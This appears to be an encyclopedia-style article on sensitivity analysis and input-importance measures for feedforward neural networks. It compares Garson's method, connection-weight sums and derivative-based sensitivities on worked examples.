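# Sensitivity analysis and measures of input importance for feedforward neural networks

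## What a feedforward network computes and what it means for an input to matter

A feedforward neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. Signals pass in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of simple units to the output, and each connection has an adjustable strength called its connection weight. Training sets these weights from examples. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a network's output responds to changes in its inputs. An importance measure condenses this response into one number per input, so that a user can rank the inputs (a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, say) by how much each matters to the trained network or its accuracy. Researchers have proposed such measures since the late 1980s. The measures define importance in different ways and can rank the same network's inputs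 differently.

### From the inputs to the output

Most of the classical measures assume a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. Let the inputs be $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and let there be $L$ hidden units. Hidden unit $j$ multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_j$, the bias. The result is the unit's net input:

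$$net_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,x_i$$

The unit then passes its net input through a fixed curve $f$, the activation function, and the output is a weighted sum of what comes out:

$$y = c + \sum_{j=1}^{L} v_j\, f(net_j)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to the output, and $c$ is the output's bias. Some networks also apply a nonlinear function to the final sum, for instance to keep a predicted probability between 0 and 1.

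In the older literature, $f$ is usually an S-shaped curve, either the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to +1, or the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which runs from 0 to 1. Later networks mostly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is zero for a negative net input and equal to the net input otherwise. Sarle (2002), in the Usenet FAQ he maintained (*comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7*), explains that hidden units need a nonlinear $f$ because a linear function of linear functions is also linear, so with a linear $f$ the hidden layer would add nothing.

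In a purely linear network, the effect of input $i$ is a single slope, $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$, which is the same for every case and can be read like a regression coefficient. When the activation function $f$ is nonlinear, the slope depends on the values of all the inputs, and this dependence causes nearly every difficulty with importance measures.

Training begins with small random weights. The training program runs the examples through the network and measures the error, often as the average squared difference between each output and its target (the known right answer). It then calculates how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Because the procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, they need not be easy for a person to interpret.

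Inputs come in arbitrary units, and modellers usually rescale them first, commonly to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or to the range from −1 to +1. In principle this is unnecessary because, as Sarle points out, the weights and biases can absorb any rescaling of the inputs and leave the outputs unchanged. If a river's depth is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, for example, the matching weights shrink to a hundredth while the predictions stay the same. Raw weights and raw slopes are therefore comparable between inputs only on a common scale. Rescaling also makes training easier. Sarle trained a hundred small networks to determine whether the number of ones among five binary inputs was odd (a parity problem). With the inputs coded 0 and 1, very few networks reached a low error. Far more did when he recoded the inputs as −1 and +1, because the data then surrounded the origin,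 where the hidden units' boundaries start out.

Categorical variables must also be coded as numbers. Coding red, green and blue as 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order that colours do not have, with green halfway between red and blue. Dummy coding instead gives each category its own input, which is 1 for cases in that category and 0 for the rest. In a network with biases, one of these inputs is redundant, and modellers normally drop it. The single variable of interest, colour, is then spread over two or three inputs, each with its own importance score. Values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4 for red, also do not correspond to any real car.

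The S-shaped curves have flat ends, where a unit is saturated and small changes in its net input have almost no effect. A tanh unit with a net input of 3 has an output of 0.995. Raising the net input to 4 increases the output by 0.004, while lowering it to 0 reduces the output by 0.995. An input to this unit therefore appears negligible when it is changed slightly but may appear decisive when it is removed. When the incoming weights are very large, a unit can saturate on practically every case, and it then acts as an additional bias.

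### Why people wanted a ranking

One reason for measuring the importance of inputs was to remove irrelevant ones, which cost money to collect and make a network larger and more dependent on large amounts of data. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky proposed estimating the relevance of each input and hidden unit, which they defined as the increase in the network's error when that unit is removed. Measuring this directly takes a separate run over the data for every unit. They instead multiplied each unit's signal by a coefficient, with 1 meaning the unit is present and 0 meaning it is absent, and estimated the increase from the derivative of the error with respect to the coefficient at 1. The derivative fluctuated strongly over time, and they got better results from a running average that gives older values less weight.

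Another motive was to explain a network's output. The rival technology of the time was the expert system, a program that reasons from written rules and can list the rules behind a conclusion. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 magazine article, contrasted this with a neural network, which stores what it has learned in numerical weights, from which it is hard to extract an explanation in words. The article offered sensitivity analysis as a way to find out at least how the inputs affect the current output. The complaint persisted, and *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) noted that ecologists were adopting networks as a powerful statistical technique while critics called them a "black box" that revealed little about the contributions of individual variables.

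A ranking also lets a specialist check a model against what the field already knows. If a network for diagnosing heart attacks relied on the patient's file number and ignored chest pain, a cardiologist would want to know before anyone used the network, even if it scored well on the test cases.

These methods became popular in several fields, including ecology. Medical researchers applied them to the early diagnosis of heart attacks and to survival after trauma, and engineers applied them to nuclear power plants. Finance researchers used them in work on bond forecasting and company failure. *Determining the saliency of input variables in neural network classifiers* (1997) used simulated data to test a ranking based on connection weights, then illustrated it with data on firms that had been acquired or liquidated. In most of these applications, the user had a modest number of named variables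 and some prior opinion about each, which is an easier setting than an image with thousands of pixels.

### What "important" can mean

Sarle's FAQ includes the question "How to measure importance of inputs?", but Sarle thought the answer was too long for the FAQ and referred readers to a separate note, which later citations date to 2000. He also pointed to a bibliography on the subject, with the advice "don't believe everything you read in those papers." Importance is hard to measure partly because the word covers several quantities, and a method can measure one of them correctly but be useless for another.

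An input can affect a network's output without making it more accurate. Suppose a network has too many weights for its data and has fitted a chance pattern in patients' admission numbers. Its predictions for new patients will vary with the admission number, and this will make them less accurate. The admission number is then important if we measure importance by the effect on the output, even though it increases the error and the hospital would do better to drop it. One can calculate effects on the output without targets, and so for cases whose right answer is unknown. Calculating effects on the error requires targets, and the result also depends on whether one uses the training cases or new ones.

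Importance also depends on whether the question is about one prediction or the whole data set. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which inputs counted in that one application, while the bank's auditor wants to know which count across all of them. An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a single prediction, but the early literature on networks mostly dealt with single rankings for the whole data set. *Variable Importance Plots*, which introduces a software package for such rankings, covers only these global methods. In a linear model with inputs on a common scale, the slopes are the same for every applicant, so the two questions differ little. In a network, income may decide one application but have no influence on another in which heavy debts have saturated the relevant hidden units. Any global score has to average over such cases, and the choice of average can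 change the ranking.

An importance score can describe either the trained network or the data. For example, a data set might hold each person's height in both centimetres and inches, and a network trained on it might use only the centimetres. Shuffling the centimetre values among the cases would then make the predictions much worse. This increase in error is the input's permutation importance. But a new network trained without the centimetres would use the inches and lose no accuracy, so the centimetres are dispensable in the data even though the first network relies on them. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this contrast in terms of probability distributions. Shuffling draws an input's values from its overall distribution, regardless of the other inputs. The alternative is to draw values that fit the other inputs of the same case, which comes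 close to refitting the model without the input and measuring the drop in accuracy.

If the fitted network is poor, we can learn little about the world from its importance scores, and *Variable Importance Plots* warns that unimportant inputs can appear relatively important. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Munich, Koenig argues for formal rules of interpretation that tie each importance score to a specific aspect of the model or the data, because users often confuse the two.

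Even a perfectly accurate ranking of the inputs to a perfectly accurate network doesn't show what would happen if somebody intervened to change one. The number of drugs a patient takes may predict death in hospital very well because sicker patients get more drugs, but it doesn't follow that stopping the drugs would save anyone. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) defines importance as each variable's contribution to a model's fit, which is a predictive notion, but proposes it for judging the practical effects of variables and discusses its uses in interventions and causal analysis. Moving from prediction to intervention requires assumptions about what causes what, which a network's weights don't contain. Koenig likewise found a causal perspective vital, and distinguishes recourse, which is advice to a person on what to change to get a different decision, from scientific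 inference. The two purposes call for different quantities. Most of the measures from the neural network literature are predictive, even if their users hoped to learn about causes.

### Three places to look

In 2003, Juan José Montaño and Alfonso Palmer grouped the existing methods by whether they use the network's weights, its output, or its error. Some methods use the magnitude of the weights, such as Garson's method, which converts products of connection weights into percentage shares. Others measure how the output changes as an input changes, either analytically, through partial derivatives, or numerically, as in their own numeric sensitivity analysis, which calculates slopes between the averages of groups of cases. The rest measure changes in the error, as in clamping, where the analyst holds one input at a fixed value and records how much the error increases.

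The three kinds of method also differ in the data they require. Pure weight methods need no data, output methods need cases, and error methods need cases with known targets. All three approaches remained in use after the period in which they were developed. For example, *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) presented a software package built on the partial derivatives, whose stated uses include measuring variable importance.

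### A small network to test them on

Disagreements between the measures are easier to follow on a network small enough to calculate by hand. The worked network has two inputs, two tanh hidden units and no biases:

$$y = \tanh(2x_1 + x_2) - \tanh(2x_1 - x_2)$$

The weights from $x_1$ are 2 and 2, those from $x_2$ are 1 and −1, and the two output weights are +1 and −1. The data set has four cases, one for each way of setting the two inputs to +0.5 or −0.5. The targets equal the outputs, so the network's error is zero.

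| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $\tanh(2x_1+x_2)$ | $\tanh(2x_1-x_2)$ | output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.905 | +0.462 | +0.443 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.462 | −0.905 | +0.443 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.462 | +0.905 | −0.443 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.905 | −0.462 | −0.443 |

The output is +0.443 when $x_2$ is positive and −0.443 when it is negative, whatever $x_1$ is. So does $x_1$ matter?

The input $x_1$ can be deleted if the network will only be used on the four cases in the table, but it should be kept if the network will be run on new values of $x_1$. A network with a single hidden unit and no connection to $x_1$, $y = 0.959\,\tanh(x_2)$, reproduces all four targets to three decimals. In the original network, the weights from $x_1$ are twice the size of those from $x_2$, and both hidden units change a good deal when $x_1$ changes sign. These changes cancel at the output because the four cases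 sit at equal distances on either side of zero. Away from those points, $x_1$ has a large effect. With $x_2$ held at +0.5, the output is 0.92 at $x_1 = 0$, 0.44 at $x_1 = 0.5$ and 0.08 at $x_1 = 1$.

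## Importance read from the connection weights

The simplest way to see what a trained network relies on is to look at the weights that leave each input. *Feature Saliency Measures* calls this a weight-based philosophy, in which each input is scored by the relative size of its weights. In the worked network, the size of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is 2.83 for $x_1$ and 1.41 for $x_2$.

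Large weights into the hidden layer don't guarantee that an input is important, however. In *Redes neuronales artificiales*, Montaño, Palmer and Fernández credit this warning to a 1993 handbook by Masters. A strong signal into a hidden unit has little effect on the output if the unit's output weight is close to zero. Later measures therefore combine each weight $w_{ij}$ with the output weight $v_j$ of the hidden unit it leads to. They differ mainly in how they treat signs and scale.

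### Garson's shares

G. David Garson proposed the best-known of these measures in 1991, in the magazine *AI Expert*. It ignores signs and divides each hidden unit among the inputs. Input $i$'s share of hidden unit $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} |w_{rj}|}$$

The measure then averages an input's shares over the hidden units, and units with a large output weight count for more:

$$Q_i = \frac{\sum_{j} s_{ij}\,|v_j|}{\sum_{j} |v_j|}$$

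The scores of all the inputs add up to 100%. In the worked network, the weights into the first hidden unit are 2 and 1, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of that unit and $x_2$ one third. The weights into the other hidden unit are 2 and −1, which give the same split because Garson's measure uses absolute values. Both output weights have an absolute value of 1, so the two units count equally. The measure is therefore 67% for $x_1$ and 33% for $x_2$.

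These figures describe how strongly the inputs drive the hidden units, not the output, which never depends on $x_1$ in the four cases.

Taking absolute values also means that an input scores zero only if every path from it to the output contains a zero weight. Training rarely produces exact zeros, so irrelevant inputs keep a share of the importance from small leftover weights. In a network with many such inputs, these shares can add up to a substantial part of the total.

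### Two formulas under one name

Another formula also goes by Garson's name. It multiplies each input weight by the output weight before calculating the shares:

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j} \frac{|w_{ij}\,v_j|}{\sum_{r} |w_{rj}\,v_j|} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j} s_{ij}$$

The output weight $v_j$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Every hidden unit then counts equally, however little it contributes to the output. Below, "weighted" refers to the formula that keeps the output weights, and "unweighted" to the one in which they cancel.

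Published accounts disagree about whether Garson's formula is the weighted or the unweighted one. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, cite his article directly and give the weighted formula, as do Montaño and his co-authors. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, cite the same article but describe the unweighted formula. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021) do the same in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*. They note that Garson's original was not available and refer readers to Olden's 2004 paper and a 1995 paper by Goh.

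Software implementations also differ. In NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistics language R, the code in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the output weights and then divides by totals that contain them, so these weights cancel and the code calculates the unweighted formula. Its documentation refers readers to Goh's appendix for details, and another help page in the package, *Variable importance using connection weights*, describes the algorithm as Garson's, "modified by Goh 1995". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cancellation originated with Goh. Montaño and Palmer's program, Sensitivity Neural Network 1.0, implements the methods in their article, where Garson's measure has the weighted form.

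In the worked network the choice makes no difference, because the two output weights are equal in size. A network with two ReLU hidden units shows what can go wrong with each formula:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$$

The two inputs play identical roles, and both formulas give each input 50%. Multiplying the weight into the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because a ReLU unit with ten times the net input has ten times the output. But the weighted formula now gives $x_1$ a share of 0.1/1.1, or 9%, and $x_2$ a share of 91%. For any positive factor $c$, $x_1$'s share is $1/(1+c)$, which can be anything between 0 and 100%. The prediction error is the same for every $c$, so the data can't determine the ranking.

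When a tanh network's net inputs are small, its weights can also be rescaled between layers with little change in its output. For inputs between −1 and +1, the network $10\tanh(0.1x_1) + 100\tanh(0.01x_2)$ stays very close to $x_1 + x_2$, yet the weighted formula again gives importances of 9% and 91%.

The unweighted formula passes this test because it ignores the size of the output weights, but it therefore counts a hidden unit that barely affects the output as much as any other. Adding a third hidden unit to the original ReLU network, connected only to $x_1$ and with an output weight of 0.001, barely changes the output. But two of the three hidden units now take input only from $x_1$, so its share rises to 67%. Ten such units would raise it to 92%. If the output weight were exactly zero, the formula would divide zero by zero.

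| Network | Weighted formula | Unweighted formula | Connection-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu($x_1$) + relu($x_2$) | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 / 1 |
| First unit's weights multiplied and divided by 10 | 9% / 91% | 50% / 50% | 1 / 1 |
| Extra unit 0.001·relu($x_1$) | 50% / 50% | 67% / 33% | 1.001 / 1 |

### Keeping the signs

The last column of the table holds the connection-weight sum, the measure that Olden and his co-authors put forward as an alternative to Garson's. It keeps the signs and leaves out the shares:

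$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

It passes both ReLU tests because it uses only the products $w_{ij}v_j$. Rescaling a unit does not change these products, and a unit with a tiny output weight adds a tiny product. In the worked network, $x_1$ scores $2 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = 0$ and $x_2$ scores $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$, so the ranking is the reverse of Garson's.

The sign of the sum also shows whether an input tends to raise or lower the output, which Garson's shares can't do. The sum's size has no upper limit, and the help page for NeuralNetTools advises against comparing values between models. Yoon and colleagues had earlier turned the same sum into a signed share by dividing each $C_i$ by the total of the absolute values, which gives 0% and 100% on the worked network. *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance* (Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues, 2021)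 presents the absolute value of this signed share as "Garson's" method, so a reported Garson score for $x_1$ can be 67% or 0%, depending on which published formula was used.

The products in the signed sum can cancel even when the input's effects on the output do not. For example, the network $y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_1)$ computes the absolute value of its only input, $x_1$. The products are $1 \times 1$ and $(-1) \times 1$, so the connection-weight sum is zero, even though $x_1$ alone determines the output.

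Mak and Blanning asked 36 senior MBA students to judge whether a firm should launch a new product, and trained a network with seven binary inputs and three hidden units on the answers. Garson's measure, Yoon's signed share and a new signed measure of their own all ranked the firm's position in its industry first. Garson's measure ranked financial strength second, while the two signed measures ranked the cost of market development second. This difference may have arisen because financial strength counted against a launch through one hidden unit and in favour of it through another. Opposite effects partly cancel in a signed sum, whereas Garson's measure adds their magnitudes. Mak and Blanning interpreted the two hidden units as two types of firm, one dominant but short of money and the other rich but new to the market. There was no known correct ranking for comparison, and three methods that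 used no neural network (logit regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree algorithm) all ranked expected demand growth first.

Simulations with known answers haven't settled the dispute over signs. Olden and colleagues found the connection-weight sum more accurate, while Fischer (2015) found Garson's method preferable.

### The weight product

Tchaban, Taylor and Griffin (1998), in *Establishing impacts of the inputs in a feedforward neural network*, tested a different method on a network that forecast turnover for a British retailer from real marketing data, and compared the results with a sensitivity analysis. Their measure, the weight product, multiplies the connection-weight sum by the ratio of the input's value to the output's value:

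$$WP_i = \frac{x_i}{y}\sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

The ratio differs from case to case, so the analyst calculates the weight product for every case and takes the mean and standard deviation. In the worked network, the weight product for $x_1$ is zero in all four cases because its connection-weight sum is zero. For $x_2$, the ratio is 0.5/0.443 in two cases and −0.5/−0.443 in the other two, so the weight product is 2.26 in every case.

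In a linear network, the weight product is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. With the output weights and tanh units of the worked network, the weight product of 2.26 is too high. Raising $x_2$ by 1% from +0.5 raises the output by only about 1.1%, because the hidden units are partly saturated, which the formula leaves out.

The ratio also makes the score depend on where zero falls on the input and output scales. Suppose a linear network computes $y = 10 + x$ and the data contain $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. The weight products are 0.048 and −0.053, so an input that always raises the output gets a slightly negative average. If the same input were coded as 1 and 2, the average would be positive. Inputs centred on zero often cause this problem. An output close to zero is worse, because the ratio becomes very large and one case can dominate the average.

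### Where weight measures work well

Weight-based measures are quick to compute. Pizarroso and colleagues, who favour derivatives, acknowledge that derivatives take longer to compute than Garson's or Olden's measure, especially for larger networks and data sets. The difference is much greater for methods that retrain the network on many different sets of inputs. Hsu, Huang and Schuschel (2002), in *The ANNIGMA-wrapper approach to fast feature selection for neural nets*, considered such a search too computationally demanding for real networks with many candidate inputs, and used a weight-based score to direct it. Garson's and Olden's measures also require only the trained network, so they can be calculated without access to the training data, such as confidential patient records.

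The connection-weight sum is exact for a linear network and nearly exact for tanh units whose net inputs stay close to zero, where the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1. At a net input of 0.3, for example, a tanh unit outputs 0.291. Logistic units have a slope of one quarter in the middle of their range, which shrinks all effects by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

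Kingston and her co-authors tested the connection-weight sum on a simulated series with a known linear rule. Each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. They gave the network fifteen past values as inputs and then pruned it. They retrained it many times on shuffled targets and kept an input only if its sum exceeded 95% of the sums from the shuffled data. After several rounds, only the three correct inputs remained, with no hidden units. Their weights were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 with the more accurate of two training algorithms. This is good evidence for the pruning procedure, but a network without hidden units is a linear model, so its final weights could safely be read as slopes.

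In *Determining the saliency of input variables in neural network classifiers*, Nath, Rajagopalan and Ryker report a broader test, comparing a weight-based measure with stepwise selection in Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. That method looks for the weighted sum of inputs that best separates groups of cases, choosing the inputs one at a time. Their Monte Carlo simulations used many randomly generated data sets and covered various network architectures and data configurations. They conclude that the weight measure "works quite well" in identifying significant variables. However, identifying significant variables is easier than ranking them, and a linear method is a weak baseline for inputs whose effect changes direction.

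Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes applied the unweighted Garson formula and the connection-weight sum to a network that forecast radon levels in an underground physics laboratory in the Pyrenees. The network had 55 ReLU hidden units and took the radon levels of the previous 12 weeks as inputs. Both measures ranked the most recent week as the most important input. This is plausible, because repeating the previous week's level as the forecast gave a root mean square error of 11.42, compared with 10.51 for the network. The connection-weight sum fell more steeply than Garson's measure for earlier weeks. Garson's flatter profile may be partly because the formula counts all 55 hidden units equally, including any that hardly affect the forecast.

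### What the weights leave out

An earlier stage of Kingston's pruning shows how misleading the sums can be once there are hidden units. In the network with all fifteen inputs and two hidden units, the values 12 and 13 steps back had sums of 3.50 and 3.53, although the rule uses neither. The largest sum for a genuine input was −1.34. Yet this network's error was 0.542, slightly lower than the 0.544 of the correct three-input network. Kingston and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong, and that this could be seen from the weights but not from the error. But they also found that the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted. Two irrelevant inputs could hardly have had such strong effects without disturbing the output, so the sums probably exaggerate those effects. Large weights into a saturated unit would produce large sums with little effect on the output.

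None of the three measures takes account of the biases, which help determine whether a unit is saturated. Garson assumed, according to Montaño and colleagues, that including them would not affect the result. An example network in the documentation of NeuralNetTools suggests otherwise. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

| | Bias | Weight from $x_1$ | Weight from $x_2$ | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
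| Hidden unit 1 | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

The unweighted Garson formula gives $x_1$ 72% of the importance, and the weighted one gives it 68%. The connection-weight sums are −0.93 and −0.21, or 81% for $x_1$ as a share. All three figures come mainly from the weight of 1.49 into hidden unit 1. But if the hidden units are logistic and the inputs lie between −1 and +1, the bias of 13.12 keeps that unit's net input above 11, where its output is 1.0000 to four decimals whatever the inputs. Only hidden unit 2 then responds to the inputs, and its two input weights are almost equal, so the true split is about 54% to 46%.

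Ignoring the data can also make these measures misleading. If an input is zero in every training case, its weights do not affect the training error, so without a penalty on large weights they stay at their random starting values. Garson's measure still assigns the input a share of the importance.

Niño-Adan and colleagues point out that the scaling of the inputs also affects the weights. Suppose the true relation is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 10 because of a few extreme values, while $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 8. A linear network trained on standardised inputs has connection-weight sums of 1 and 2. If the inputs are scaled by their ranges instead, the sums are 10 and 8, which reverses the ranking. They propose dividing each weight by the standard deviation, range or other factor used in the scaling. This makes the two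 inputs equal here, but the result again depends on the units of measurement. They remove powers of ten beforehand, which corrects for a change from metres to centimetres but not from centimetres to inches.

The formulas must be extended for networks with more than one hidden layer. NeuralNetTools does not calculate Garson's measure for these networks. The connection-weight sum is easier to extend, by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding the products. In a ReLU network, however, a path carries a signal only if all the units along it are active. If half the units in each of three hidden layers are inactive for a given case, only one path in eight carries a signal, but the sum includes every path.

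Mak and Blanning tried to account for the omitted activation function by multiplying each product $w_{ij}v_j$ by the average slope of hidden unit $j$'s activation function over the training cases. They then added up the results and converted them to signed shares. In the NeuralNetTools example, this removes the saturated unit almost entirely and gives the correct split of 54% to 46%. In the worked network, it changes nothing because both hidden units have the same average slope, 0.48, so $x_1$ still scores zero. But the slopes vary widely between cases. When both inputs are +0.5, they are 0.18 and 0.79, so the effects of a small change in $x_1$ no longer cancel.

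## Sensitivity as the derivative of the output

Mak and Blanning averaged each hidden unit's slope over all the cases before combining it with the weights. If we instead combine the weights with the hidden units' slopes at a single case, we get the exact partial derivative of the output with respect to one input at that case. Researchers call this derivative the sensitivity. It is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed.

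### The chain rule

Suppose input $i$ rises by a small amount $\delta$. The net input of hidden unit $j$ then rises by $w_{ij}\delta$. The unit's own output rises by $f'(net_j)\,w_{ij}\delta$, where $f'$ is the slope of the activation function, and this adds $v_j$ times as much to the network's output. Adding up the contributions of all the hidden units and dividing by $\delta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{ij}\,f'(net_j)\,v_j$$

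This is the connection-weight sum with one extra factor for each hidden unit. The biases, which the weight measures leave out, affect the result here because they are part of $net_j$. If the network applies a nonlinear function to its final sum, the whole expression is multiplied by the slope of that function.

The slope of the logistic function $f$ is $f(1-f)$, and the slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. In both the preprint and the journal version, the list of slopes in the NeuralSens article by Pizarroso and colleagues omits the square in the tanh formula and gives the wrong slope for the arctangent, which should be $1/(1+z^2)$.

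In the worked network, the sensitivities at the four cases are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | slope of unit 1 | slope of unit 2 | sensitivity to $x_1$ | sensitivity to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.181 | 0.786 | −1.21 | 0.967 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.786 | 0.181 | +1.21 | 0.967 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.786 | 0.181 | +1.21 | 0.967 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.181 | 0.786 | −1.21 | 0.967 |

In the first row, for example, the sensitivity to $x_1$ is $2 \times 0.181 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.786 \times (-1) = -1.21$.

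With more layers, the same steps repeat, and matrices keep the bookkeeping short. Let $W^{(l)}$ hold the weights into layer $l$, with one row for each sending unit and one column for each receiving unit. Let $D^{(l)}$ be a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the units in layer $l$ at the current case. For a network with $M$ layers of weights, the sensitivities are the entries of

$$J = W^{(1)} D^{(1)}\, W^{(2)} D^{(2)} \cdots W^{(M)} D^{(M)}$$

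The entry $J_{ik}$ is the sensitivity of output $k$ to input $i$. Multiplying out the matrices gives this entry as a sum over all paths from input $i$ to output $k$, where each path contributes the product of its weights and activation slopes. In a ReLU network, inactive units have zero slope, so paths through them contribute nothing to the sensitivity. The connection-weight sum wrongly includes these paths.

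Calculating the sensitivities takes little extra programming. Training already requires the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, and *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) describes the sensitivities as basically a by-product of training that standard software supplies.

### From many slopes to one number

A data set of $N$ cases yields $N$ sensitivities for each input. Write $s_{in}$ for the sensitivity to input $i$ at case $n$. The usual summaries are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and the maximum size:

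$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} s_{in} \qquad SD_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} (s_{in}-\bar{s}_i)^2} \qquad RMS_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} s_{in}^2} \qquad \max_n |s_{in}|$$

The squared root mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so it is large if the slopes are consistently steep in one direction or if they vary a lot. For the worked network the summaries are:

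| | mean | standard deviation | root mean square | maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| $x_2$ | 0.967 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The mean ranks $x_2$ first and makes $x_1$ look irrelevant, while the root mean square and the maximum rank $x_1$ first. The mean measures how the average output would change if an input rose slightly in every case. For $x_1$ that change is zero, because the output rises in two cases and falls in two. The root mean square measures how strongly individual outputs respond, whatever the direction.

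Positive and negative slopes often cancel when averaged over real data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. Demand falls as cold days get milder, because people heat less, and rises as hot days get hotter, because they use air conditioning. The sensitivity to temperature is therefore negative in winter and positive in summer, and a yearly mean would hide much of the effect of temperature.

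Their simulated example shows how the mean and the standard deviation work together. They drew three inputs from a standard normal distribution and calculated the output as

$$Y = X_1^2 - 0.5\,X_2 + 0.1\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. $X_3$ has no effect, but they gave it to the network anyway. A network with ten hidden units produced these summaries, shown next to the values that follow from the formula:

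| | mean (true) | standard deviation (true) | root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | −0.005 (0) | 1.945 (2) | 1.945 |
| $X_2$ | −0.486 (−0.5) | 0.067 (0) | 0.490 |
| $X_3$ | −0.003 (0) | 0.030 (0) | 0.030 |

In Pizarroso and colleagues' interpretation of such a table, an input has no effect if its mean and standard deviation are both near zero. A mean clearly different from zero with a standard deviation near zero indicates a linear effect, because the slope is the same everywhere. A large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear effect, whatever the mean. Here their rules correctly classify $X_3$ as absent, $X_2$ as linear and $X_1$ as nonlinear.

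The rules don't specify how small "near zero" is, and Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that setting a limit for the standard deviation is not trivial. A large standard deviation can also come from an interaction, as in $Y = X_1X_2$, where the output is linear in each input with a slope that depends on the other input. The summaries cover only the cases in the data. In the worked network, the standard deviation for $x_2$ is zero, which suggests a linear effect with a slope of 0.967, but the slope at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ is 2.

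### Discarding inputs and choosing networks

An early use of sensitivities was to find inputs that a network did not need. The analyst trains a network on all the candidate inputs, summarises the sensitivities, removes the inputs with the lowest scores and trains again. Pizarroso and colleagues cite Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete (1994) and Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) among the researchers who defended derivatives for this purpose. They also credit the 1994 paper as a source of the root mean square summary.

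The choice of summary affects which inputs are removed. In the simulated example, the root mean square sensitivity to $X_3$ is about a sixteenth of that to $X_2$, so $X_3$ is the obvious input to remove. Someone who used the mean sensitivity would also remove $X_1$, the input with the strongest effect.

Ecologists adopted the method at about the same time. Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, describe a 1995 proposal by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek to use partial derivatives to judge how well a network would generalise. This use, which compares whole networks instead of inputs, is plausible because a network that has fitted the noise in its training data often has steep slopes, so small differences between cases lead to large differences in its predictions. In 1999 Dimopoulos, Lek and two co-authors published a study relating lead concentrations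 in grasses in Athens to permanent features of the city. Pizarroso and colleagues list the study among the early applications of the partial derivatives method.

### α-curves

The root mean square can miss an input that matters a great deal in a few cases and hardly at all in the rest. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, therefore suggest plotting a whole family of averages:

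$$M_\alpha(i) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}|s_{in}|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The α-curve of an input shows $M_\alpha$ for every $\alpha \geq 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives the mean size of the slopes, at $\alpha = 2$ their root mean square, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the maximum size. The ordinary mean, in which positive and negative slopes cancel, is not on the curve. The curve never falls, because a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the steepest slopes. Plots of the curve usually run from $\alpha = 1$ to 16, with the maximum shown separately.

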